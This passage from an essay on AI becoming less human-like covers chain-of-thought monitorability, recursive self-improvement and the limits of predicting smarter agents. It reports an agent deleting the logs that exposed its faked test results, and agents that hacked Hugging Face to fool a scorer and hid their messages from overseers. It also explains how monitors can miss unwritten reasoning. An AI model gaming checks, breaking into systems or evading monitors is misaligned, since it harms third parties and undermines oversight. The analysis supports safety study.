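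OpenAI staff initially attributed the change to ability. In September, Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that Astra's drop in monitorability came from a jump in intelligence, not from its architecture or from direct training on its reasoning. The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes him but doubts that this is the whole explanation. Its author would have expected a model of Astra's general ability to reach about five to nine minutes on the UK institute's test, well short of 30. Redwood Research calls the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it.

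Pachocki, writing in the same month as Korbak, gives better pretraining as one of the causes. According to Инк, a Russian business magazine, an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra found that architectural choices, training methods and the wish to save computing power were causes too, along with growing ability. This list is broader than Korbak's, but a short news summary can't show how much weight each cause deserves.

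Pretraining on human text, and not only reinforcement learning, can move a model away from human methods, because published writing leaves out most of the work behind it. A mathematician who spent a morning on a calculation may print only the result, and a model trained to predict the next token gets a lower penalty if it can work out that result immediately. The better the model gets at imitating the published text, the more of the author's scrap-paper work it has to do internally, without writing out the steps.

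If pretraining is the main cause, a ban on looping would slow the trend without stopping it. If Astra's design matters more than OpenAI has suggested, developers could reverse some of the change by choosing a shallower design. The published evidence doesn't show which is true. The doubling of depth looks small beside the nearly sevenfold increase in the difficulty of the problems solved, but nobody has shown how the two should be related.

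### What models still write down

Astra's limit of roughly 40 minutes is also a reason to keep reading chains of thought. Much of the work people most want to check, such as a long research project or a complex cyberattack, takes a skilled person days. A model that can't do it in one silent step has to write something along the way. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in text that seems to be about something else.

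Written reasoning has also helped in a real investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative, and investigators relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that investigators had few other ways to do it.

OpenAI studied monitoring more systematically in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025. It found that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective for detecting misbehaviour than watching only its actions and answers, and that longer chains of thought are easier to monitor. The study predates Astra, and its second finding is less reassuring now that the chains are getting shorter. According to 凤凰网科技, the UK institute, which has tested the newer models, still considers monitoring useful, especially when a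 model would need to reason at length to do something harmful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

A model can also reason silently in many short steps, writing harmless-looking notes in between. A developer who reads those notes may see the plan but not the reasons for it, or the facts the model looked up but not its conclusions. So over a long task, a model can leave more reasoning unwritten than the limit on a single silent step suggests.

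Developers have some choice about this. Инк describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a more powerful one with a short chain. The small model is easier to oversee but needs more computing power to reach the same result. Looping may save only a modest amount of computing power. Kahn mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but a September 2026 study described by Raschka, which compared the two designs at equal cost per token, size and memory, put the saving in training at about 7% to 18%. Even that is a lot of money for a company that handles millions of requests a day, and an AI designing its own successor might see the same advantage.

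## Whether self-improvement would carry AI further from the human pattern

AI systems already do part of the research that produces their successors. If they did most of it, they would also make many of the choices that now keep models similar to people, such as what to train on and which designs to keep.

### Good's argument and a missing premise

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for runaway improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far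 behind.

The argument is about how capable the machines become, and it would work equally well for machines that think like us. Good thought the designers of the first such machine would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and he based his ideas about its memory on a theory of how groups of neurons store meaning. After many successors, the result could in principle still be a mind that thinks like ours, only much faster and better informed.

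The conclusion that AI would become less human also requires the premise that choosing successors for their performance does not preserve human-likeness. This is plausible, because a score usually depends on results and not on the method that produced them. Human-likeness could be lost because it reduces performance, so that better designs tend to be less human. It could also be lost if it has no effect on performance, since selection would then do nothing to preserve it, though it would not work against it either.

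### What an AI could change

An AI working on its successor could change the training data, the training method, the architecture or the hardware.

New training data would probably move the system least from the human pattern, as long as most of it was still in human languages. An AI might filter human text more strictly or write its own exercises. If it replaced all human text with records of its own experiments, its successor would be trained more like AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without data from human games.

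Changing the training method can have a larger effect. A different reward can make a model routinely use a method it almost never used before, and a new learning rule would affect everything the system learns afterwards. The architecture determines where reasoning takes place, for example in words or in vectors. A system designed to reason for thousands of steps in vectors would no longer need words for most of its thinking, although it might still behave quite conventionally if it had trained on human text.

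Hardware mainly affects speed and size, but size may matter a great deal. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky noted that humans have only about four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, and asked readers to imagine an AI that suddenly acquired a thousand times as much computing power. Better hardware also makes other changes practical, such as far longer reinforcement learning.

### A toy model of drift

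An illustration with invented numbers shows how quickly selection could add up. Suppose a developer, human or AI, produces 100 candidate successors, keeps the one that performs best, and uses it as the starting point for the next 100. Each candidate has a performance P and a human-likeness H, both measured in standard deviations from the average of its batch. They are related by

H = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) · ε

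where ρ is the correlation between them and ε is random variation with a standard deviation of 1.

The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If ρ, the correlation between the selected trait and human-likeness, is −0.2, the winner's expected human-likeness is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 standard deviations below its batch's average. A correlation of −0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in human-likeness, yet ten generations of this selection would lower expected human-likeness by five standard deviations.

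If ρ is zero, the expected change in human-likeness is zero, but human-likeness still wanders because each winner's value is a random draw. After n generations it is typically about √n from where it started, in either direction, which is 2 after four generations, 3 after ten and 10 after a hundred. If ρ is −0.2, the average losses over the same periods are 2, 5 and 50. An observer who had watched only four generations could therefore easily mistake wandering for drift. When ρ is −0.2, keeping the best of 10,000 designs instead of the best of 100 raises the average loss per generation only from 0.5 to about 0.8.

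Nobody knows the real correlation, and it may change. The studies of reading times and vision found that AI models became more like people as they improved, then less like them, which would mean that ρ started positive and became negative. Human-likeness also has several parts, so a company could select for warm, familiar conversation while the underlying computations became less human. Finally, the model measures distance in standard deviations among the candidates. If the 100 designs are all minor variations on one architecture, five standard deviations might not be very far.

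The model also assumes that a successor inherits all of its predecessor's distance from human thinking. In practice, developers usually train a new base model on a large amount of human text, which reduces that distance. Suppose a successor keeps only a fraction k of its predecessor's distance and then moves another 0.5 standard deviations away. Over successive generations, the distance levels off at 0.5/(1 − k), which is 1 standard deviation if k is 0.5 and 5 if k is 0.9. Human data can therefore stop the drift without reversing it, and the final distance depends heavily on k.

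### What would keep successors near us

Text by earlier models has a mixed effect on k. It is in human languages and mostly about things people care about, so it passes on human patterns indirectly. But it can also pass on the earlier model's own patterns. As machine-made text replaces human text, a new model should stay closer to its predecessor, which keeps it close to people only if the predecessor was close to them.

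Developers can also select for human-likeness directly, for example by rejecting designs whose reasoning they can't read. In the toy model, if they choose the candidate with the highest P + 0.2H instead of the highest P, the average drift stops and they give up only about 2% of the performance gained in each generation. But they can't observe H. If their best measure correlates with real human-likeness at only 0.5, they have to double its weight to 0.4 to stop the drift, and the loss rises to about 8%. A measure based on the chain of thought would also miss any reasoning the model doesn't write out.

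Companies may have a commercial reason to accept a penalty for keeping reasoning readable. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting general AI progress to be increasingly limited by how far monitoring can be trusted. If a company can't deploy a model that it can't monitor, readable reasoning is part of what makes a model useful. Kahn also notes a tension in Pachocki's position, since he wants companies to slow down but sees the need for defensive systems as the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. A company in a hurry to build defences might decide that even a 2% penalty was too much.

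Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, gave a reason to expect some likeness to human thinking even if nobody selects for it. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), an essay on whether we could talk to extraterrestrials, he argued that very different minds would arrive at some of the same ideas, because those ideas are far simpler than anything else that would do the same job.

His evidence came from an experiment with Turing machines, which are minimal computers defined by short lists of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow ran the first few thousand. Some stopped at once, many erased their input, and most repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer. A mind that starts its search with simple processes should therefore come across ordinary arithmetic long before it finds any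 alternative.

Arithmetic doesn't have close variants, either. Minsky invites readers to build a number system without the number 4. If they decide that 2 plus 2 is 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once the system is consistent again, they have only renamed the old numbers.

Minsky suspected that any intelligent mind would arrive at similar ideas of objects, causes and goals. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion possible combinations, so a mind that did not group features into objects would never see the same thing twice and could not learn from experience. Any mind with limited time and materials also has to break hard problems into easier ones, and needs some notion of a goal to tell whether it is making progress.

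Minsky called his arguments for convergence very weak and thought they might hold only for fairly early stages of mental evolution. Complicated ideas have many workable variants, so minds should stop converging at some point. A self-improving AI would already have the simple ideas and would be adding complicated ones. Minsky's argument also supports shared concepts better than shared methods. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a schoolchild get the same answer to 36 + 59 by different methods. Work on the Platonic representation hypothesis gives some modern support for convergence, though it mostly shows similarities between models rather than between models and people.

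An AI with goals of its own might also be cautious about change. It would want any successor it chose to share those goals, whatever they were, but like us, it could not predict exactly what something smarter would do. It might therefore make small changes and prefer designs it could check. This would slow self-improvement, but the successor would only have to be understandable to its predecessor, perhaps in a form that no person could follow.

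### Hanson and Yudkowsky on what minds inherit

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about self-improvement on a shared blog in late 2008. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), in which "foom" means very rapid growth in one AI's abilities. They disagreed mainly about how fast this growth would be, but also about how much of a human mind an AI would need.

Hanson thought a mind was mostly content. Cells, brains, farming and industry have each added useful innovations to a growing stock, and those innovations carry beliefs and values with them. Our descendants might run on computers, and later designers might move the contents of their minds into new architectures. The resulting machines would inherit a great deal from us. Hanson contrasted this with an AI that reinvents everything from its architecture and raw data, which he took to be Yudkowsky's view.

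Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had described his views badly. But when he listed his positions two days later, he said that intelligence is mostly about architecture, and about being able to learn many things rather than knowing them. He thought a well-designed mind could do more than a human with less data, and would need much less of the content humans have accumulated, although it might still read that content.

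Besides citing the vast space of possible minds, Yudkowsky argued that evolution had put the human brain together haphazardly, so a designer should be able to do much better. Hanson agreed that better architectures might well be possible, but objected that this didn't show how much architecture matters compared with content, or how easy the improvements would be to find.

Hanson didn't expect human values to last, though. He thought beliefs and values would keep changing as innovations accumulated, citing his ems' relaxed attitude to death as an example. Yudkowsky asked why this wasn't a disaster, since a universe run by agents who share few of our values would seem to contain little that we value. Hanson answered that he was describing the future rather than wishing for it, and that this particular change didn't seem terrible to him.

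Yudkowsky expected any change in an AI's values to be brief. In what he called the default case, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and its values may drift in the process. Eventually it becomes smart enough to guarantee that further changes will not alter its values, which then stay fixed forever. On this account, an AI's wish to trust its successor takes effect too late to preserve anything human in those values.

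Current models look more like Hanson's picture in one respect, because nearly all of them start with an enormous amount of human text, far more than a person needs. But they learn from it by a general method. Hanson had shown some sympathy for Cyc, a project that collected common-sense knowledge as statements for a computer to use, and Yudkowsky's low opinion of that approach has held up well. Neither man's forecast of what happens to values has had a real test, since no AI has yet produced its own line of successors without people choosing among them.

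### Learning rules that no person wrote

In reinforcement learning, an update rule determines how a system changes after each experience. One classic rule, which people worked out by hand, fits on a line:

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the system's estimate of the reward that will follow from situation s. When the system receives a reward r and moves to situation s′, it discounts its estimate for s′ slightly, by the factor γ, and adds r. It then moves V(s) a fraction α of the way towards that total. Anyone who learns the symbols can see what the rule does and why it should work.

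In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues had a computer search for a rule instead. The search covered both what a system should predict and how it should learn from its predictions, and it produced an alternative to V. The rule also worked fairly well on Atari games, even though the researchers had used only toy problems in the search.

A later project at Google DeepMind went much further. Its learning rule, DiscoRL, is itself a neural network (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*). The network begins with random weights, so at first it changes the agents that use it more or less at random. The researchers let a large population of agents learn different games with the rule, measured how well they did, and calculated how to adjust the network so that agents would learn better. Each agent also made extra predictions that had no assigned meaning,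 and the training process could develop a use for them. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), which repeated the procedure on a smaller scale, the best version of DiscoRL trained on 57 Atari games used about 34 billion steps of experience.

DiscoRL matched or beat the leading human-designed rules on several benchmarks, including games that were not used in the search. It also improved when the researchers used more games, and more varied ones, in the search.

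People could interpret part of the rule. The researchers found that the extra predictions had come to track things a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and how undecided the agent would be about its actions. People can describe both, though no one had thought of building a rule around those predictions. But nobody can read the whole rule from the network's weights as they can read the equation above.

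DiscoRL is therefore evidence of a change in kind, because the machine learned both the behaviour and the learning rule, which researchers used to write themselves. It isn't yet recursive self-improvement, because people chose the games, the measure of success and the form of the search, and the rule trained game-playing agents rather than a better DiscoRL. Researchers are still finding out where it works. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compares it with handmade rules in cooperative games, where an agent's learning keeps changing what its partner has to learn.

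### Programs that rewrite programs

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, comes closer to literal self-improvement. It is a coding agent (a program built around a language model) that edits its own code. Each new version attempts a set of real programming problems. The system archives versions, including some mediocre ones, and later versions can branch from them. Over 80 rounds, its score on a standard test rose from 20% to 50%.

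The system made progress faster, but through changes that a human engineer might have made, such as better tools for viewing and editing files, and producing several solutions before choosing one. The underlying language model never changed. But one episode shows how selecting for a score can go wrong. The researchers asked the system to stop the agent from making up the results of tests that it hadn't run. One version got a perfect score by removing the log entries that the researchers used to detect the made-up results.

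AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, applies a similar process to other programs. Language models propose changes to a piece of code, automatic tests score them, and the best versions advance to the next round. In 2025 it sped up part of the software used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%. Gemini models were among those proposing the changes, so the loop that Good described did exist, but the gain was far too small to count as an intelligence explosion.

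AlphaEvolve has also produced learning algorithms for games such as poker, in which players can't see everything. A standard approach is regret minimisation, in which a program records how much better it would have done with other moves. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes a new variant that discounts past results according to how volatile they have been. The variant beat the best existing methods, and the paper's summary describes its mechanisms as non-intuitive. Unlike DiscoRL's network, it is code that people can read line by line and test. An automated search can evidently find methods that people wouldn't have thought of and still express them in a form people can study.

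### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the most detailed published account of AI at work inside a leading company, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures how long agents ran. An agent may produce much more or much less in eight hours than a researcher does in a day, so the figure does not support Kahn's description of it as more than three days of research output for each human day. OpenAI also said that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

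People still set priorities, judged which ideas to pursue, and decided whether to scale up a system or stop. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November follow-up, estimates that the agents' rate of success without help on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months.

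These measure speed and how much work people hand over. They don't show that the agents' research is taking an unusual direction, and people limit how far it could do so as long as they choose the projects. Pachocki, whom Kahn quotes, thinks the hard part of automating AI research will be keeping people involved in the improvement process.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied overall progress at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it found that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase,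 Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

Anthropic's staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous work. In informal polls, some had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR's own estimate also has problems, because the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

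METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a naive extrapolation gives less than a year to full recursive self-improvement. The writer Ramez Naam disputes such forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show the length of real work tasks that AI can handle growing much more slowly than the forecasts imply. Both could be partly right, because a company can speed up considerably by handing many short tasks to AI. But Good's argument also requires AI to take over the long, messy ones.

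### Whether AI researchers have strange ideas

AI could double the speed of research while doing exactly what human researchers would have done. Finding out whether it does something different requires looking at the experiments it chooses.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. A model or a human expert designed the experiments, and the same coding agent ran them in both cases, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

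The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), reaching the same score in less than half the computing time. Since December 2025 the leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of the final result, regardless of computing time, had doubled only every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant sign of acceleration.

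To assess how original the work was, Jaffe and Sherburn then had an AI model with web access sort 540 of the models' chosen solutions into four classes. *Tuned* solutions followed an existing recipe, *composed* ones combined published parts, *modified* ones changed the structure of at least one part, and *invented* ones had a part that didn't exist in the literature. The better attempts contained more composed and modified solutions, but there were no invented ones among the 540 or among about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts.

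The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their solutions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. A week or so with a single processor may be a poor setting for invention, so the result doesn't show that models are less original than people. Still, the models' gain in efficiency came without any visible departure from published methods. *rTaste* (2026) found something similar when it asked models to propose small experiments inspired by a recent paper. Most proposals were sound, but many researchers would have made most of them, and few opened a new direction.

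Claude Fable 5.1 worked somewhat differently from the strongest human experts in TasteVal, but the differences seem to reflect haste more than an alien way of thinking. The experts began by measuring how much a result varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, and it often combined several training runs into one where a person would change a single thing.

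Jaffe and Sherburn put their numbers into an existing forecasting model, assuming the trend would continue. The probability that better research judgement alone would sustain runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work) moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. Their problems were easy to score, and when they hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of two AI models fell by half or more. They also suspect that progress could slow if it came to depend on new ideas.

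Self-improvement might carry AI further from the human pattern even if the AIs doing the research have no new ideas. DiscoRL's extra predictions came from 34 billion steps of trying things and keeping what worked, not from the people who built it. A conventional AI researcher could set up the same kind of search for its successor's learning rule or architecture and adopt whatever scored best. Reviewers would find nothing unusual in its proposals, because only the result would be unfamiliar.

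## Why a smarter or stranger agent is hard to predict

An AI may be hard to predict because it is better than we are at what it is doing, or because it works so differently from us that our usual ways of guessing what someone will do don't apply. Either can be true without the other.

### Vinge's principle

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge encountered the problem of superior intelligence while writing fiction. He had published a story about a chimpanzee with artificially boosted intelligence and tried to write a similar one about a human. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge applied the same idea to the real future. He expected people to be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and thought our forecasting methods would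 fail after that.

Later writers turned this into an argument about prediction. *Vinge's Principle*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains it with the chess computer Deep Blue. If an ordinary chess player could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, she could make those moves herself and play as well as Deep Blue. But she plays much worse, so she can't predict all its moves.

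The argument is sound, but it only rules out perfect prediction. Ann can easily predict that Deep Blue will recapture a queen. If she had an independent 95% chance of predicting each move, she would get every move right in only about 13% of 40-move games (0.95⁴⁰). The moves she missed would probably include the ones that beat her.

A reader of the Arbital page objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its calculations on paper. This is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who spent one second on each would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its calculations, and over a thousand years for a three-minute move. The claim that a smarter agent is hard to predict is about what people can predict with their own ability in the time available. Developers can get around this limit by running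 a second copy of an AI, but they only learn how it behaves in situations they think to give it.

### Surer outcomes, less certain moves

Chess players use ratings, devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, to estimate how a match will go. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Equally rated players each expect to score 0.5 per game. A player with a 400-point rating lead expects about 0.91, and one with an 800-point lead expects about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the weaker player would expect to score about nine in the first case and one in the second.

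So the outcome becomes more certain as the gap grows. The formula doesn't cover individual moves, but Vinge's argument suggests that they become harder for the weaker player to foresee, because the stronger player more often notices something the weaker one has missed. Writers on AI call this combination Vingean uncertainty.

A smarter agent's unpredictability differs from ordinary randomness. Suppose Ann is playing chess against Deep Blue and writes down a probability for each move it might make. A programmer then builds a second player that picks moves at random with those probabilities. Ann's forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but she should expect a much easier game against the random one. A move she thought unlikely is probably good for a reason she missed if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if the random player does.

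Ann can be confident about the result because she knows that Deep Blue is trying to win. If she didn't know whether it was playing to win or to lose, knowing how skilled it is would barely help her predict the result. Outside games, people are often least sure about an AI's goal.

### Where the principle applies

An adult can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so even a superintelligence could only draw against them. Computer scientists worked out perfect play for draughts in 2007, but nobody can memorise it, so a strong program can still surprise any human opponent. Whether a domain is rich enough for Vinge's principle to apply therefore depends on who is predicting, though programming, science and politics are rich enough for everyone.

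Even a simple game runs on a physical machine. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a hypothetical tic-tac-toe program that turns its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. The example is silly, but engineers sometimes wrongly assume that a test environment is closed.

A strategy can also depend on facts the predictor doesn't know. Arbital's example is a person from the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to bring in cold water from the river, but they wouldn't recognize a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution.

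These limits matter to anyone approving the design of a smarter system, because they can't check everything it will do. The programmers of a chess computer can't check its move in every position, but they can check a general statement, such as "for every position, the program plays the move that it estimates is most likely to win". Similarly, programmers can prove that sorting software will put every possible list in order without looking at any particular list.

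An AI designing a smarter successor could check it in the same way, but someone first has to state the property they want to prove. "The output is in order" is easy to define, but there is no agreed definition of "it does nothing its makers would object to". Developers can't yet prove even much simpler statements about how a large language model will behave, and they approve models based on tests instead.

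### Imagining oneself in its place

We often predict other people by empathy. To guess how a friend will feel about missing a train, we imagine missing it ourselves. Our own brain supplies the reaction, so we don't need a theory of how annoyance works. This works as long as the friend's brain reacts in a similar way.

When we imagine ourselves in the place of a mind unlike our own, our brain still produces a prediction, and it may feel just as convincing as a prediction about another person. This is why Yudkowsky warned against predicting an AI this way.

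As Arbital points out, an AI can be less competent than a person overall and still be unpredictable if it looks for strategies where people seldom look. About a decade ago, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to collect the same few targets over and over instead of finishing the course. A person would want to finish the race, but the agent had learned only from the score.

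People can also predict behaviour without empathy. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals, then work out what it would do if it acted on them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. Someone can use this description to predict how bears will respond to a warmer climate without knowing what it is like to be a bear.

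Experience also tends to make a strange agent easier to predict. A shepherd who has worked with a sheepdog for years can predict it very well. But AI companies replace their models every few months, and it's hard to know how much experience with one model applies to the next. Experience helps less when the agent is smarter. A weak player who has studied a thousand of Deep Blue's games will still lose to it.

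### What happened at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of these ideas because investigators have described in detail what the AI agents did and what surprised people. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent received software with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some tasks in the test are impossible.

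Agents that were stuck discovered they could leave messages for one another in a service meant for installing software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

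The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the automatic scorer so that they could fool it. They had already found a way to work out the flag for any task, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version of the test didn't make this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed without attacking anyone. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected that the agents wanted to steal the answers. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists this among five things she got wrong, along with the scale of the attack and the amount of illicit messaging.

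The agents also had an odd sense of what was off limits. One proposed sending a dataset's owner a single polite email to ask for access, and asked the others to approve or veto it. Another vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. Meanwhile, agents were using other people's passwords and breaking into servers. Most people would consider breaking into someone's servers much worse than sending them a polite email. The email would have gone out through a system the agents had already broken into, so the veto makes more sense, but that hardly explains why they were willing to continue the break-in.

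Pachocki uses the incident to show how training can fail to generalise. The agents kept to the rule against social engineering but broke other rules implied by the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. A human employee who had learned not to trick people into giving up their passwords would normally understand that stealing the passwords was wrong too.

Some of the agents' behaviour was familiar, though. Some pressed others to risk failing their own tasks for the good of the group, which Cotra describes as very human. One agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. Semafor's *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) notes that because the agents wrote in English,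 their message board looked eerily like a group of people talking. This makes it tempting to read the agents as people even where the comparison fails.

Strangeness was only one reason the attack came as a surprise. The agents also combined several previously unknown security flaws, which is the kind of surprise Vinge's principle would lead us to expect from a very able hacker. Ordinary human failure played a part too. One OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was.

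OpenAI could explain much of the behaviour afterwards. Training had rewarded some complicated forms of cheating, and the company thinks that agents which had learned to collaborate on shared tasks kept doing so on tasks they were meant to do alone. The agents also behaved fairly consistently once the message board existed. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them soon joined it. Someone who knew about the board and saw the first few agents join the attack could have made a good guess about the rest.

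The account of the agents' motives is less certain than the numbers. It comes from the agents' written reasoning, which was so long that METR delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR warns that these AI analysts made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they studied.

### What computability theory rules out

Some researchers have argued that predicting an advanced AI is mathematically impossible. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues try to prove that no program can reliably determine whether a superintelligence will harm people.

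The proof starts from the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a checker could do this, a programmer could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code. The second program would then run forever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and stop if the checker predicted that it would run forever. The checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

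Alfonseca and colleagues then take any program T with any input I and write a new program:

1. Run T on I, without letting it affect the outside world.
2. If T stops, harm people.

The new program harms people if and only if T stops, so anyone with a perfect harm-checker could use it to solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, gives a more general result. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of how a program is written, such as its number of lines, which is easy to count.

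These results are correct, but they are about all programs at once. A programmer can still prove that a particular program prints the date and then stops. The paper by Alfonseca and colleagues illustrates the difference with "busy beavers", which are very small programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method can identify them. In 2016 the best known program with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had been able to determine whether about 40 others ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of those cases and proved that the best known program was the best possible.

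The results also have little to do with intelligence, since they apply to spreadsheets as much as to superintelligence. They assume a machine with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle one could run any program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would mean it was in a loop. This doesn't help in practice, because a single gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states. The practical obstacle is the size of the system, which would remain even without Turing's theorem.

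Engineers can also block any program that they can't prove safe. This would stop every harmful program, but also many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues don't count this as containment, because their definition requires the controller to let every harmless program run. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of software, such as train scheduling systems, but argue that an AI able to help with epidemics or climate change would have to be too general to verify. They may be right, but they haven't proved it, and a very general program can still have some properties that people can prove.

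### How much past behaviour gives away

Bellot and colleagues ask what we can rule out about an agent's behavior in one setting after watching it in another, which is closer to what developers need to know. They assume that the agent knows what its decisions would lead to in the setting where it is watched, and always chooses the decision it expects to work best. The observer sees the agent's choices and their results, but can't look inside it.

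The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In its original setting, 40 of every 100 patients have good blood pressure. Treatment B works for all 40 of them, and treatment A works for 20 of them. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who all have good blood pressure because they take a second drug. Which treatment would the AI choose for them?

The observer can't rule out either choice, even though B looks like the obvious one, because nobody has seen how the other 60 patients respond once the drug has changed their blood pressure. If the AI believes that A would work for all 60 and B for none, it will expect A to help 80 patients and B only 40, and choose A. If it believes the reverse, it will expect B to help all 100 and A only 20, and choose B. Both beliefs fit everything the AI has seen and done.

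The observer does better when more of the new setting is familiar. Let p be the share of patients who already had good blood pressure, and let g be the difference between the two treatments' success rates among them. For this example, the condition that Bellot and colleagues derive for ruling out the worse treatment becomes

p × g > 1 − p

The left side is the known advantage of the better treatment, and the right side is the largest opposite effect that the unfamiliar patients could have. Here g, the difference in success rates, is 0.5, so p, the share of patients who are familiar, would have to be more than two-thirds. If the difference were only 0.1, more than 91% of the patients would have to be familiar.

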